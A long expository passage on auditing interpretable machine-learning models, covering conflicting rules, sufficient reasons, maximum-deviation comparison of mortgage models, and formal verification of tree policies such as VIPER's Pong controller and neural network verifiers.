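where $b_t(x)$ is 1 if rule $t$ applies to the input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_t$ is the rule's score. A positive total means yes. The learner adds rules one at a time, choosing each to reduce the errors left by the total so far. This technique, called boosting, often produces accurate models from simple parts. The first rule is a default rule with no conditions, so it contributes to every total instead of waiting for the others to fail.

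A lender could use a model like this with a default score of +0.2, a score of +1.0 for an income over 50, and a score of −0.8 for a debt ratio over 0.5. For an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 0.7, the two rules have opposite effects, but adding the scores still gives a definite result. The total is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the model approves the loan. If the income is 30 instead, the total is −0.6 and the model refuses the loan.

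Siala and colleagues acknowledge that Boomer's rules overlap by design, and say they report its results for completeness. Their count probably also overstates the disagreement, because they treat any two rules with different outputs as opposing. The average Boomer model has 49 different outputs among its 97 rules, so a rule that adds 0.3 and a rule that adds 0.5 are counted as conflicting even though both make the same answer more likely.

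An auditor can't interpret a Boomer rule by itself, because the decision depends on the total score. The rule "Debt ratio over 0.5: −0.8" doesn't determine whether a particular heavy debtor gets a loan. The auditor would have to use the solver to check totals, for example whether any applicant with a debt ratio over 0.9 can reach a positive score.

### The rule that applies may not be the reason

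Even without a conflict, the rule that applies to an input can be a poor guide to why the model gave its answer. A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the answer, whatever else is true of the input. Suppose the model $f$ gives the answer $c$ for an input $v$. A set $S$ of columns is sufficient if

$$\text{for every possible } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } f(x) = c,$$

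and it is a sufficient reason if no column in it is unnecessary. The research literature calls this an abductive explanation. The definition also works with conditions such as "debt ratio up to 0.5" in place of exact values.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show the problem with a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read an email:

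```
long: skip
short:
    new thread: read
    follow-up:
        known author: read
        unknown author: skip
```

A short follow-up from a known author reaches "read" through three conditions, but only two are needed. The sufficient reason consists of the facts about the email that rule out every path ending in "skip". Its short length rules out the path for long emails, and its known author rules out the path for unknown authors. The person therefore reads any short email from a known author, regardless of the thread.

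In some cases no tree can avoid this. Izza and colleagues consider a function that is true if at least one of $m$ inputs is true:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \dots \vee x_m,$$

where $\vee$ means "or". Imagine an alarm connected to ten sensors. A tree has to ask about the sensors one after another, so if only the last one has tripped, the path contains nine conditions about quiet sensors and one about the sensor that set off the alarm. The last condition alone guarantees the answer.

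Learned trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues used Interpretable AI to train a tree on a lending dataset, and 73% of its 23 paths contained at least one irrelevant column. Those paths covered 80% of all possible inputs. Siala and colleagues also found redundant conditions in most of their trees. Of the 196 scikit-learn trees that choose an answer, 175 had globally redundant conditions, which is apparently every tree that finished in time. On average, a third of the conditions in those trees were globally redundant. Interpretable AI's trees had less global redundancy, which appeared in 135 of 177 trees and affected an average of 10% of conditions. Trees that predict a number had almost no global redundancy, because two leaves rarely predict exactly the same number. But most had paths with a condition that followed from the others, such as "income over 20" on a path that also requires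 an income over 50.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. That seems too strong for auditing. A path with an unnecessary condition is still a true statement about the tree, and an auditor who checks every path will not miss any behaviour. The mistake is to infer that the condition is necessary, for example by assuming that the person would skip the email if it started a new thread.

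Rule lists can mislead in a worse way, because the conditions of the rule that applies may not be enough to guarantee its outcome. The loan list approves applicants with heavy debts if their incomes are high, so the sufficient reason for a refusal must include the low income as well as the heavy debts.

When the default rule applies, there are no conditions to read. The list approves an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.2, and the sufficient reason is the debt ratio alone, because anyone with a debt ratio up to 0.5 gets a loan from either the top line or the default. None of the three lines contains this policy, and a loan officer would probably want to know about it.

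Other rules in a list can also make some of a rule's conditions unnecessary. In one of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples, the rule that applies has five conditions, but the first two are enough to guarantee the answer, because if any of the other three fails, another rule in the list gives the same answer.

Siala and colleagues also checked Anchor, a tool that explains individual predictions of unreadable models. Each explanation gives conditions under which the model is supposed to keep giving the same answer. If two explanations apply to the same possible input but give different answers, at least one is wrong about that input. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, between 0.25% and 9.4% of pairs with different answers conflicted in this way. These rates are far lower than Orange's, partly because Anchor's explanations can have up to 17 conditions. But Orange has a procedure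 for settling its conflicts, whereas a conflict in Anchor means someone has been given a false explanation of the model.

### How hard it is to find the reason

For a decision tree, a computer can find a sufficient reason quickly by working through the paths, as in the email example. For a rule list, no fast general method is known. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that finding a sufficient reason is NP-hard. This means that a method whose running time always stayed within a fixed power of the list's length would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result doesn't prove that the running time must grow exponentially.

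The source of the difficulty is easiest to see in the related problem of deciding whether a rule list ever gives a particular answer. Any logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables, in which each requirement is that at least one of several conditions holds, can be turned into a rule list. Each requirement becomes a rule that refuses an input if all of its conditions fail, and a final rule approves everything else. The list then approves exactly the inputs that meet every requirement. A quick way to tell whether such a list ever approves anything would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

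Conflicts are easy to check one pair of rules at a time, at least when the background facts are only about ranges of values. Gaps are harder to find because the solver has to make every rule fail at once, and making one rule fail may force another to apply. The search for gaps is also the default-rule check.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev similarly prove that deciding whether any change to a given input would change a rule list's answer is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Even if a lender publishes all its rules, it may be very hard to work out what would have to change for a refused applicant to be accepted.

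In practice, solvers can handle these problems well. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it a common misconception that large NP-hard problems can't be solved, and the experiments on rule lists support the paper's view. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used Orange to learn 360 lists from 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. On a laptop, their program found every sufficient reason for every row of data within half an hour per list. So the hardness result is mainly a limit on human readers. The output can also be hard to read, because the sufficient reasons for some lists averaged as many as 15.8 conditions.

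### When a person can do it by hand

A person can always get a correct explanation from a tree by following the path, though the explanation may include irrelevant conditions. For a rule list, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a procedure that a patient reader could follow. The reader starts with the conditions of the rule that applies, then, for each earlier rule with a different answer, adds one fact about the input that stopped that rule from applying. The resulting conditions always guarantee the answer, but there can be many more of them than necessary. When they tested a version of this procedure on rule lists from many datasets, on average about half of the conditions were unnecessary in the worst dataset.

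Siala and colleagues prove that, in a rule set where each condition fixes a column to one value, the conditions of a rule that applies and conflicts with no other rule are enough to guarantee the answer. If the whole set has no conflicts or redundant conditions, those conditions are also a sufficient reason, meaning that none can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A person can then read the reason directly from the rule, but someone must first run the solver to establish that the set has no conflicts or redundant conditions.

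Very short rule lists are manageable too. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out CORELS and similar learners partly because these learners produced lists of only a couple of rules, which were too simple to be interesting.

Even specialists make mistakes on small examples, so the limit comes sooner than one might expect. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev present a list of six rules and a default, and write that the default decides an input in which all six variables are false. But the fifth rule applies to that input, because it only requires the first and third variables to be false. Siala and colleagues describe one rule in a set of four as redundant, but an input with a salary, a weight of 95, a size of 150 and any colour except blue meets only that rule.

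## Comparing a new mortgage model with a trusted one over every possible applicant

A solver can find two rules that conflict, but it can't determine which gives the bad answer, because it has no standard to compare them with. Wei and colleagues use a second model as the standard. Suppose a lender wants to replace a mortgage model it trusts with a more accurate one. The method searches a chosen range of possible applicants for the one on whom the two models' predictions differ most. A person then reviews that applicant and decides which model is right.

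The size of the largest disagreement is the maximum deviation:

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the new model, $f_0$ is the reference model, $C$ is the set of inputs to search, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. In the mortgage example, each output is a probability of approval, and $D$ is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If the models gave only yes-or-no answers, all disagreements would be the same size.

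### Choosing the reference and the applicants

The reference could be a formula that professionals have used for decades, such as the FICO credit score or the CHADS2 score for the risk of stroke. It could also be a readable model that experts have checked, or the version of a product already in use. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a modified medical device show that the device is substantially equivalent to an approved one, and Wei and colleagues propose a small maximum deviation as evidence of this equivalence.

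These references don't all deserve the same trust. Years of use are good evidence about the cases that came up, but on any other input the old model may be just as much of a guess as the new one.

The set $C$ should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely. Wei and colleagues cite a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, which is rare but possible. The set can also include people unlike those in the training data, such as women when the model was trained only on men. If $C$ held only the lender's 100 past loans, comparing the loan tree with the loan rule list would show no deviation, because the two disagree only about low earners with few debts and the past loans include none.

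A very wide $C$ includes people who cannot exist. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues therefore build $C$ from boxes around each person in the test data. A box contains every input whose columns all lie within a distance $r$ of that person's values, after rescaling to make the columns comparable. With $r = 0$, $C$ is the test data. Once $r$ reaches 1, a categorical column such as marital status can take any value, and with no limit on $r$, $C$ is the whole input space.

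### Two small trees

Suppose the reference is a tree with one question:

```
high debt: 0.1
low debt: 0.8
```

The new tree asks about preapproval first:

```
preapproved: 0.9
not preapproved:
    high debt: 0.2
    low debt: 0.7
```

The reference has two leaves and the new tree has three, which makes six pairs of leaves. Two of those pairs have nobody in common, because no applicant has both high and low debt. The other four cover every possible applicant:

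| Applicant | New tree | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preapproved, high debt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Preapproved, low debt | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Not preapproved, high debt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not preapproved, low debt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The maximum deviation is 0.8, for preapproved applicants with high debt. Someone who read only the new tree might well accept the line "preapproved: 0.9", which sounds reasonable, without noticing that it also covers applicants with high debt.

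The result is exact because a tree gives the same answer throughout a leaf. Where a leaf from one tree overlaps a leaf from the other, everyone gets the same two numbers, so one subtraction covers all of them, including people unlike anyone in the data. The method also takes little computation, since two trees with 100 leaves each need at most 10,000 subtractions. The computer checks whether two leaves overlap by comparing their ranges column by column. The same method works for rule lists with one condition per rule, since such a list is a tree that branches on one side only.

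### Why other models are harder

Additive models, the kind that exposed the asthma pattern, also allow an exact answer. The computer takes each leaf of the reference tree in turn, where the reference gives a constant, and looks for the highest and lowest totals the additive model can reach there. If the model has no terms for pairs of variables and the columns can vary independently, it can treat each variable separately:

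$$\max_{x} \sum_j f_j(x_j) = \sum_j \max_{x_j} f_j(x_j).$$

Suppose that, among applicants with high debt, a preapproval adds 2 to the log-odds, no preapproval adds 0, and loan size adds between −1 and 1. The highest total is 3, a probability of about 0.95, and the lowest is −1, about 0.27. The reference model gives 0.1, so the largest deviation in that leaf is about 0.85. With 40 variables, the computer would need 40 short searches to find each total, while searching every combination of values would take too long to be practical.

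A tree ensemble adds up or averages the answers of many trees, and practitioners often prefer ensembles for tabular data (*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, 2025). An applicant lands in one leaf of every tree, so the computer has to find the most extreme total among the combinations of leaves that a single applicant could reach. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$ combinations.

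Wei and colleagues search these combinations one tree at a time, keeping a lower and an upper bound on the maximum deviation. The lower bound is the largest deviation found so far. For the upper bound, the program picks the worst leaf from each tree it hasn't reached yet, considering only leaves that overlap with those already chosen. The picked leaves may contradict one another, so the real maximum may be lower than this bound, but it can't be higher. If the search hits its two-hour limit, the answer is the range between the two bounds.

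An unfinished search can still be useful if the upper bound is low. On a third dataset, of Lending Club loans, the upper bound stayed around 0.7 however many trees the ensemble had, which rules out very little. On the income data described below, the upper bound fell as the ensemble grew, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the model smoother.

With a black box, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. There are search methods with guarantees for this situation, but the guarantees assume that the deviation changes fairly smoothly near its peak, and they improve slowly. After $q$ queries, the gap between the largest deviation found and the true maximum is at most a constant times

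$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{1/(v+2)},$$

where $v$ is larger when more of the input space comes close to the maximum. If $v$ is 10, halving the guaranteed gap takes more than 4,000 times as many queries.

A readable surrogate would get around this only if someone could prove a limit on its error over all inputs. If the surrogate never differs from a neural network by more than 0.05, and never differs from the reference model by more than 0.2, then the network can't differ from the reference model by more than 0.25. But a surrogate with 99% fidelity may still be far off on some inputs. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit over all inputs, and proving one may be as hard as the original problem.

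### What the comparison found

For the mortgage example, Wei and colleagues used applications that US lenders reported to the government in 2018. They kept ordinary loans to people buying a single-family home to live in, dropped the demographic columns, and took a 10% sample. The models predict whether the lender approved the application, which happened about 93% of the time. The reference model is a decision tree with eight leaves and an AUC of 0.75, and the scenario assumes that experts have already judged it sensible. The new model is additive, and the best models of its type reached an AUC of 0.80.

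The new additive model's predicted chance of approval was furthest above the tree's for applicants who had requested a preapproval and whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The tree gives them a low probability of approval because of their debts, while the additive model gives the preapproval request a lot of weight. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree's prediction.

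The way the sample was selected gives another reason to distrust that weight. In a preapproval programme, the lender carries out "a comprehensive analysis of the applicant's credit-worthiness", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Preapproval Programs* (2014). The column in the data records only that the applicant asked for a preapproval. Lenders report denied requests under a separate code, and the sample left out records with that code. So the people who asked and were denied are missing, and most of the remaining applicants who asked had probably already passed a credit check. A model could learn that asking is a good sign, when what mattered was passing. If a lender then used the model on everyone who asked, the model would be too generous to some of them. The comparison can't detect this problem, but it does direct an expert to the right column.

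The choice of $C$ also affects which applicant the expert sees. In the test data, the applicant with the largest conflict wants to borrow 74% of the property's value. With no limit on $r$, the applicant with the largest conflict wants to borrow less than a third of it. Both have high debts and a preapproval request, but the second is a much safer customer because the house is worth more than three times the loan. An expert could reasonably side with the tree on the first applicant and with the new model on the second.

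The second finding comes from a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The reference tree gives married, well-educated people with large capital gains a 99.6% chance of a high income. Wei and colleagues searched that leaf for the people an additive model rated least likely to have a high income, and the search converged on capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The model's curve for capital losses has an odd dip in that range, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues call the dip a possible artifact and recommend investigating it further.

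This is a good argument for including improbable inputs. With $r$ at 0.6 or less, the worst cases all had capital losses of 78 dollars or less. The dip appeared only at 0.8 and above, where the worst cases were very unusual people. With no limit on $r$, the worst case is someone aged 17 to 23 who works without pay for at most 20 hours a week, yet is married and well educated and has capital gains of over 5,000 dollars. Such a person may never appear, but the model has no pair terms, so the dip also lowers the prediction for ordinary people with capital losses in the dip's range.

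In the third example, the disagreement favoured the new model. One leaf of the mortgage tree collects the applicants left over after several clearer cases and gives them all a probability of 0.652. One of them is a Californian in the test data who has an income of $77,000 and wants to borrow 95% of the value of a house. An imaginary applicant with an income of at most $28,500, debt payments of 52% of income and a loan for the full value of the house gets the same probability. The additive model gives the second applicant a much lower probability, and Wei and colleagues say an expert might well prefer that. In that case, the deviation is due to a weakness in the reference model, so the lender shouldn't choose between models just by picking the one with the smaller maximum deviation.

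### What the comparison cannot find

If both models have the same flaw, the subtraction cancels it. An exact copy of the reference has a maximum deviation of zero, however bad the reference is. If the pneumonia researchers had compared their neural network with their logistic regression, the asthma pattern might have produced hardly any deviation, because both models had probably learned it.

The two models in the mortgage example are likely to share flaws, because Wei and colleagues trained both on the same records. Those records show lenders' decisions, not whether borrowers repaid, so both models could have learned any bad habits that lenders had in 2018. The reference tree also uses preapproval requests, so the comparison would show nothing unusual for applicants where both models reward a request by about the same amount.

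A reference from an independent source, such as a credit score built on other data, makes this less likely. Wei and colleagues say that using several references may have some benefit. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose a reference that hides the new model's problems, and recommend documenting the choice openly.

Even a small maximum deviation can change decisions if the lender applies a cut-off to the probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, a reference model's 0.51 and a new model's 0.49 differ by 0.02, but one leads to approval and the other to refusal. Unless the maximum deviation is zero, the lender has to check separately how many decisions change.

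The maximum also does not measure how common a disagreement is. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) proposes using if-then rules to describe all the regions where two models disagree, with each rule giving a range for every relevant column. A lender could then count how many of its applicants fall into each region, and an expert could judge the regions one by one instead of seeing only the worst case.

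### What current tools can do with ensembles

The difficulty with ensembles is not just a weakness of one search method. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble can ever produce a positive total is NP-complete. As in the argument about rule lists, they start from a logic puzzle, here with $m$ requirements. Each requirement becomes a small tree that gives 1 if the requirement holds and $-m$ if it fails. If every requirement holds, the total is $m$. If even one fails, the total is at most

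$$(m - 1) - m = -1.$$

The ensemble can therefore produce a positive total exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Computing the maximum deviation is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. If the reference is a constant below every possible total, adding that constant to the largest deviation gives the largest total, and the puzzle can be solved exactly when that total is positive.

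Ensembles that people train in practice may be easier to check. Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble of 1,000 trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and a solver could find the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification. They then trained another ensemble of 1,000 somewhat deeper trees to resist such changes, and the solver had not finished after a day. So the number of trees is a poor guide to whether a check will finish.

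Solvers have improved since then. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) checks whether changing only certain columns, such as protected attributes, can change an ensemble's prediction. This problem is NP-hard even when each tree has a single split, but the paper reports results for ensembles of up to 800 trees with a depth of 8. Its tool also searches for examples close to the training data. A lender will find those more believable, but an auditor looking for untrained behaviour also needs examples far from the data.

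Two ensembles can be compared exactly in at least one special case. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) shrinks an ensemble by removing trees and reweighting the rest. After each attempt, a solver looks for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original give different answers. If it finds one, the program adds that input to the list of inputs the smaller ensemble must match and tries again. If none exists, this proves that the two ensembles give the same answer on every input. For ensembles of 1,000 trees, the process took about ten minutes on one dataset and seven and a half hours on another. A lender that retrains its model has a harder problem, because the new ensemble consists of different trees. The lender would also want to know how far the probabilities differ, but this method compares only the final answers.

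*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how widespread a fault is. It divides the input space into regions within which every question in the ensemble has the same answer, then estimates the number of regions where a small change to chosen columns can shift the output by more than a set amount. The estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% confidence. With half an hour per problem, the program finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, which had 10 to 100 trees each. It finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 different questions.

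Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive in at most 1% of its input space. But the method counts a region with no real applicants as much as one with thousands, so a lender could meet the 1% limit with a model that is sensitive for half of its customers.

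## A rule-based game controller that was proved never to lose

Unlike a loan model, which judges each applicant separately, the controller of a game or a robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Researchers call the part that chooses an action in each situation a policy. Someone who reads a policy's rules may find each one sensible and still not notice that following them for forty moves can end in a crash.

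Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a solver on this problem. Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to play like a neural network. It produced a 31-node tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

### How VIPER grows the tree

Networks usually learn games by reinforcement learning: they play many times and adjust to get a higher score. Decision trees are hard to train this way. On a simple balancing task, an older method for doing so scored only 104 out of 200 points after 200,000 practice games. VIPER therefore trains a network to play the game first, then trains a tree to imitate it.

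The simplest way to copy a teacher would be to record its games and fit a tree to the recordings. But a good player rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings would contain few examples of how to get out of it. After one small mistake, the tree would be in a situation that its training data didn't cover, much like the lender with no records of low earners with few debts. VIPER avoids this by repeating four steps:

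1. The latest tree plays some games. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.)
2. The network labels every situation in those games with the action it would have chosen.
3. The program adds these examples to the ones from earlier rounds and draws a training set from all of them, favouring situations where a wrong move costs the most.
4. An ordinary tree learner fits a new tree to this training set.

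At the end, the program keeps the best tree from all the rounds. For the Atari version of Pong, it ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

The weighting in step 3 is what VIPER adds to an older method called DAgger. The weight of a situation $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the score the network can expect from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the score it can expect if it makes the move $a$ first. Suppose the ball is about to land beside the paddle, and the wrong move would end a game that could have earned another 200 points. The weight is then about 200. If the ball is far away and the paddle has plenty of time, even the worst move costs nothing, and the weight is close to zero. Some networks give only a probability for each move, and for those VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$.

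Bastani and colleagues use a small invented game to show why a tree shouldn't be trained only to agree with its teacher as often as possible. The player starts in the middle of a row of squares. The best prize lies just off the row, and to reach it the player has to walk left and turn down at one particular square. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left has nearly perfect fidelity, because it agrees with the teacher on every move except the turn, but it scores nothing. Always going right earns nearly the full score, even though it matches the teacher only on the last move.

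The weighting also keeps trees small. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

### Searching for a lost game

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player slides a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. Five numbers describe each situation: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The network lasted the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 of its test games. The tree, which has 15 questions and 16 leaves, also played perfectly.

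Fifty games without a loss are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a player that loses one game in fifty on average still has a 36% chance of achieving this.

To prove that the tree never loses, however long the game, Bastani and colleagues needed to show only that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is always more than 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down the screen and back. If the claim holds for every start in the upper half, it also holds for every later trip, so the ball never gets past the paddle.

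The solver, a program called Z3, can handle this claim because every part of it consists of linear conditions. The tree's questions compare a number with a threshold, so each leaf covers a region with straight edges. The game's physics is also linear within each region. Suppose a leaf moves the paddle left, and each move shifts it by 1 unit. While the ball is in mid-air, the next situation is

$$x' = x + v_x, \qquad y' = y + v_y, \qquad x_p' = x_p - 1,$$

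where $x$ and $y$ give the ball's position, $v_x$ and $v_y$ its velocity, and $x_p$ the paddle's position. A bounce off a side wall belongs to another region, in which $v_x$ changes sign. Combining the tree with the physics divides all possible situations into regions $S_1, \dots, S_k$, each with its own linear formula $\beta_i$ for the next situation. The condition for a legal step is

$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \left( s_{t-1} \in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = \beta_i^{T} s_{t-1} \right),$$

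meaning that whichever region the game is in, the next situation follows that region's formula. If $Y_0$ stands for the upper half of the screen, the solver then looks for a game $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{40}$ that satisfies

$$s_0 \in Y_0 \;\wedge\; \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40} \;\wedge\; s_1 \notin Y_0 \wedge \dots \wedge s_{40} \notin Y_0.$$

Any solution is a counterexample, a game in which the ball does not come back. If no solution exists, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many possible starts. Like the search for the maximum deviation between two mortgage models, this check covers inputs unlike any in the training data. But it compares the tree with the rules of the game, so it needs no second model.

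(Bastani and colleagues print "or" between the regions in $\phi_t$ where the formula above has "and". Taken literally, theirs would let the ball jump anywhere, and the solver would find a lost game for any tree. It eventually found none, so their program must have used the right version.)

The solver found a game that the controller loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues studied this game by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad move. They added a question at the top of the tree so that it picks a safer move there. Separately, they kept the original tree and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. The solver then proved that neither version can lose. Every check took just under five seconds.

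Readability helped only after the solver had shown where to look. Anyone could read the controller's fifteen questions, but Bastani and colleagues report that the solver found the fault, and they needed the lost game to find the bad move.

The network used to train the tree doesn't lose from that starting position, so the tree acquired a fault that the network lacks, even though both had perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has faults of its own. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so it would not help someone who used the tree as a surrogate and let the network play.

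### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed, the walls reflect it perfectly, and the controller knows every position and velocity exactly. It also assumes that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen. If the ball could fall more slowly than 1 unit per step, 40 steps might not be enough for the round trip, and the proof would not apply.

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the 769-node tree for Atari Pong never loses, because they had no description of the game's physics that a solver could use. They argue that requiring such a description is reasonable, because engineers have one for most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. But a description of a walking robot is an approximation, and their own work on cart-pole shows how approximation weakens a proof.

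In cart-pole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright on top of it and, in one version, also drive to the right. A tree with one question and two leaves gets a perfect score of 200, and the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of the 200-step game. Because the physics of a pole isn't linear, the proof uses a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

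In another version, the cart just has to balance the pole, and Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the system is stable. A stable system doesn't merely avoid falling over; from any start close enough to the goal, it settles at the goal. The usual proof finds an energy-like quantity $V$, called a Lyapunov function, such that

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \frac{dV}{dt} < 0 \;\text{ for every other } s \text{ near } 0,$$

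where 0 is the goal. Since $V$ keeps falling and is zero only at the goal, the system has to end up there.

The tree and the network both scored a perfect 200 again, but neither was stable. The score depends only on keeping the pole above a certain height, so a controller loses no points for letting it wobble forever, and scoring could not have revealed this untrained behaviour. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues replaced the teacher with a standard engineering controller that is itself guaranteed to be stable near the goal. The new tree has three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. They proved in 3.9 seconds that it is stable whenever all four numbers describing the cart and pole start within 0.03 of the goal. This proof also used an approximation of the physics, though a more accurate one.

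### Checkable without being readable

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, and made no claim that people could read them. Some of their trees are tiny and others are far too large for any reader:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, driving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps |
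| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Same move in situations close to five chosen ones |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The Atari check measures robustness, meaning how far the situation can change before the tree picks a different move. For each leaf with a different move, a computer calculates the distance from the current situation to the nearest point in that leaf's region, then takes the smallest of these distances. This took under three seconds per situation for the 769-node tree and about 40 seconds for DAgger's tree of almost 8,000 nodes. Nobody could read the larger tree's 4,000 questions and keep track of how they interact.

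Robustness is also a much weaker property than never losing. A tree can be very consistent about making the wrong move, and the check covered only five situations. (The tree's inputs leave out the opponent's paddle, so this player could not watch its opponent, as another Pong-playing agent turned out to do.)

### Network verification has caught up on small problems

Part of the case for trees in 2018 was that they were faster to check. Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, then one of the best tools for checking neural networks, to run the same robustness check on a network that played Atari Pong. Of the five situations they tested, four took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and Reluplex had not finished the fifth after an hour.

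Those times are now out of date. Developers of network verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eight teams entered the round described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven entered the next one, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The track included 186 problems about small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with an average time limit of about two minutes, and three tools solved all of them.

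Another set of 12 problems is closer to the toy Pong proof. Each concerns a controller and a learned safety certificate, a small network that marks some situations as safe. The verifier has to show that none of the marked situations breaks the safety rule and that the controller never leaves them, or find a counterexample. The physics is built into the network, so a general-purpose verifier can handle the whole system. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates correct and six faulty. In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to verify the stability of a neural controller was to work through the possible situations exhaustively. In their comparison, that approach covered a tiny part of the region they had proved stable for the tree.

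So people can now prove things about small controllers that aren't trees. But these certificates have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and it is still difficult to prove things about larger networks. The best tool solved 38 of 60 image-classifier problems, which the organisers chose partly for their difficulty.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The tool in second place gave none, although its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for the tools to output proofs that another program could check. An auditor who relies on a solver for a tree has the same problem, but the solver has less room for error when it compares numbers with thresholds than when it tracks thousands of multiplications.

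Most of the competition problems concern a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of single decisions, for which the tools are mature, from checks of whole sequences, which take much more computation and need a model of the environment. A policy can pass every single-step check and still fail because small errors build up. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, makes the same point about checking a network in isolation. It divides the work in two, as an earlier method for aircraft did. In that method, a proof about the physics establishes limits within which any controller is safe forever, and a network verifier then shows that the controller stays within them. This replaces a check of endless sequences with a check of single decisions, but someone has to find the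 limits first.

### Tree ensembles and formula networks

A single tree may have to be very large to play well, so later researchers tried other models that solvers can handle. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate neural networks on planning tasks, such as moving aircraft parts between transport planes and a factory. These tasks have too many situations to check individually, so the program groups situations that give the same answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can ever move from one to the other. If no chain of moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. A chain that does may be a false alarm, because one move may end in a different situation from the one where the next begins, even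 though both are in the same group. If so, the program adds questions to split the groups and tries again.

With one exception, the ensembles took less time to verify than the networks they imitated, often by a factor of ten or more. Several were proved safe, some within seconds, while the checks on their teachers had not finished after 12 hours. Jain and colleagues also found safe ensembles whose teacher was unsafe. The task was to steer a small robot that starts a few steps from a wall. The network drives into the wall, while the trees turn away at the last moment. The researchers call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it. Because a tree can also have a fault its teacher lacks, as Toy Pong showed, an auditor can't infer the safety of either from the other.

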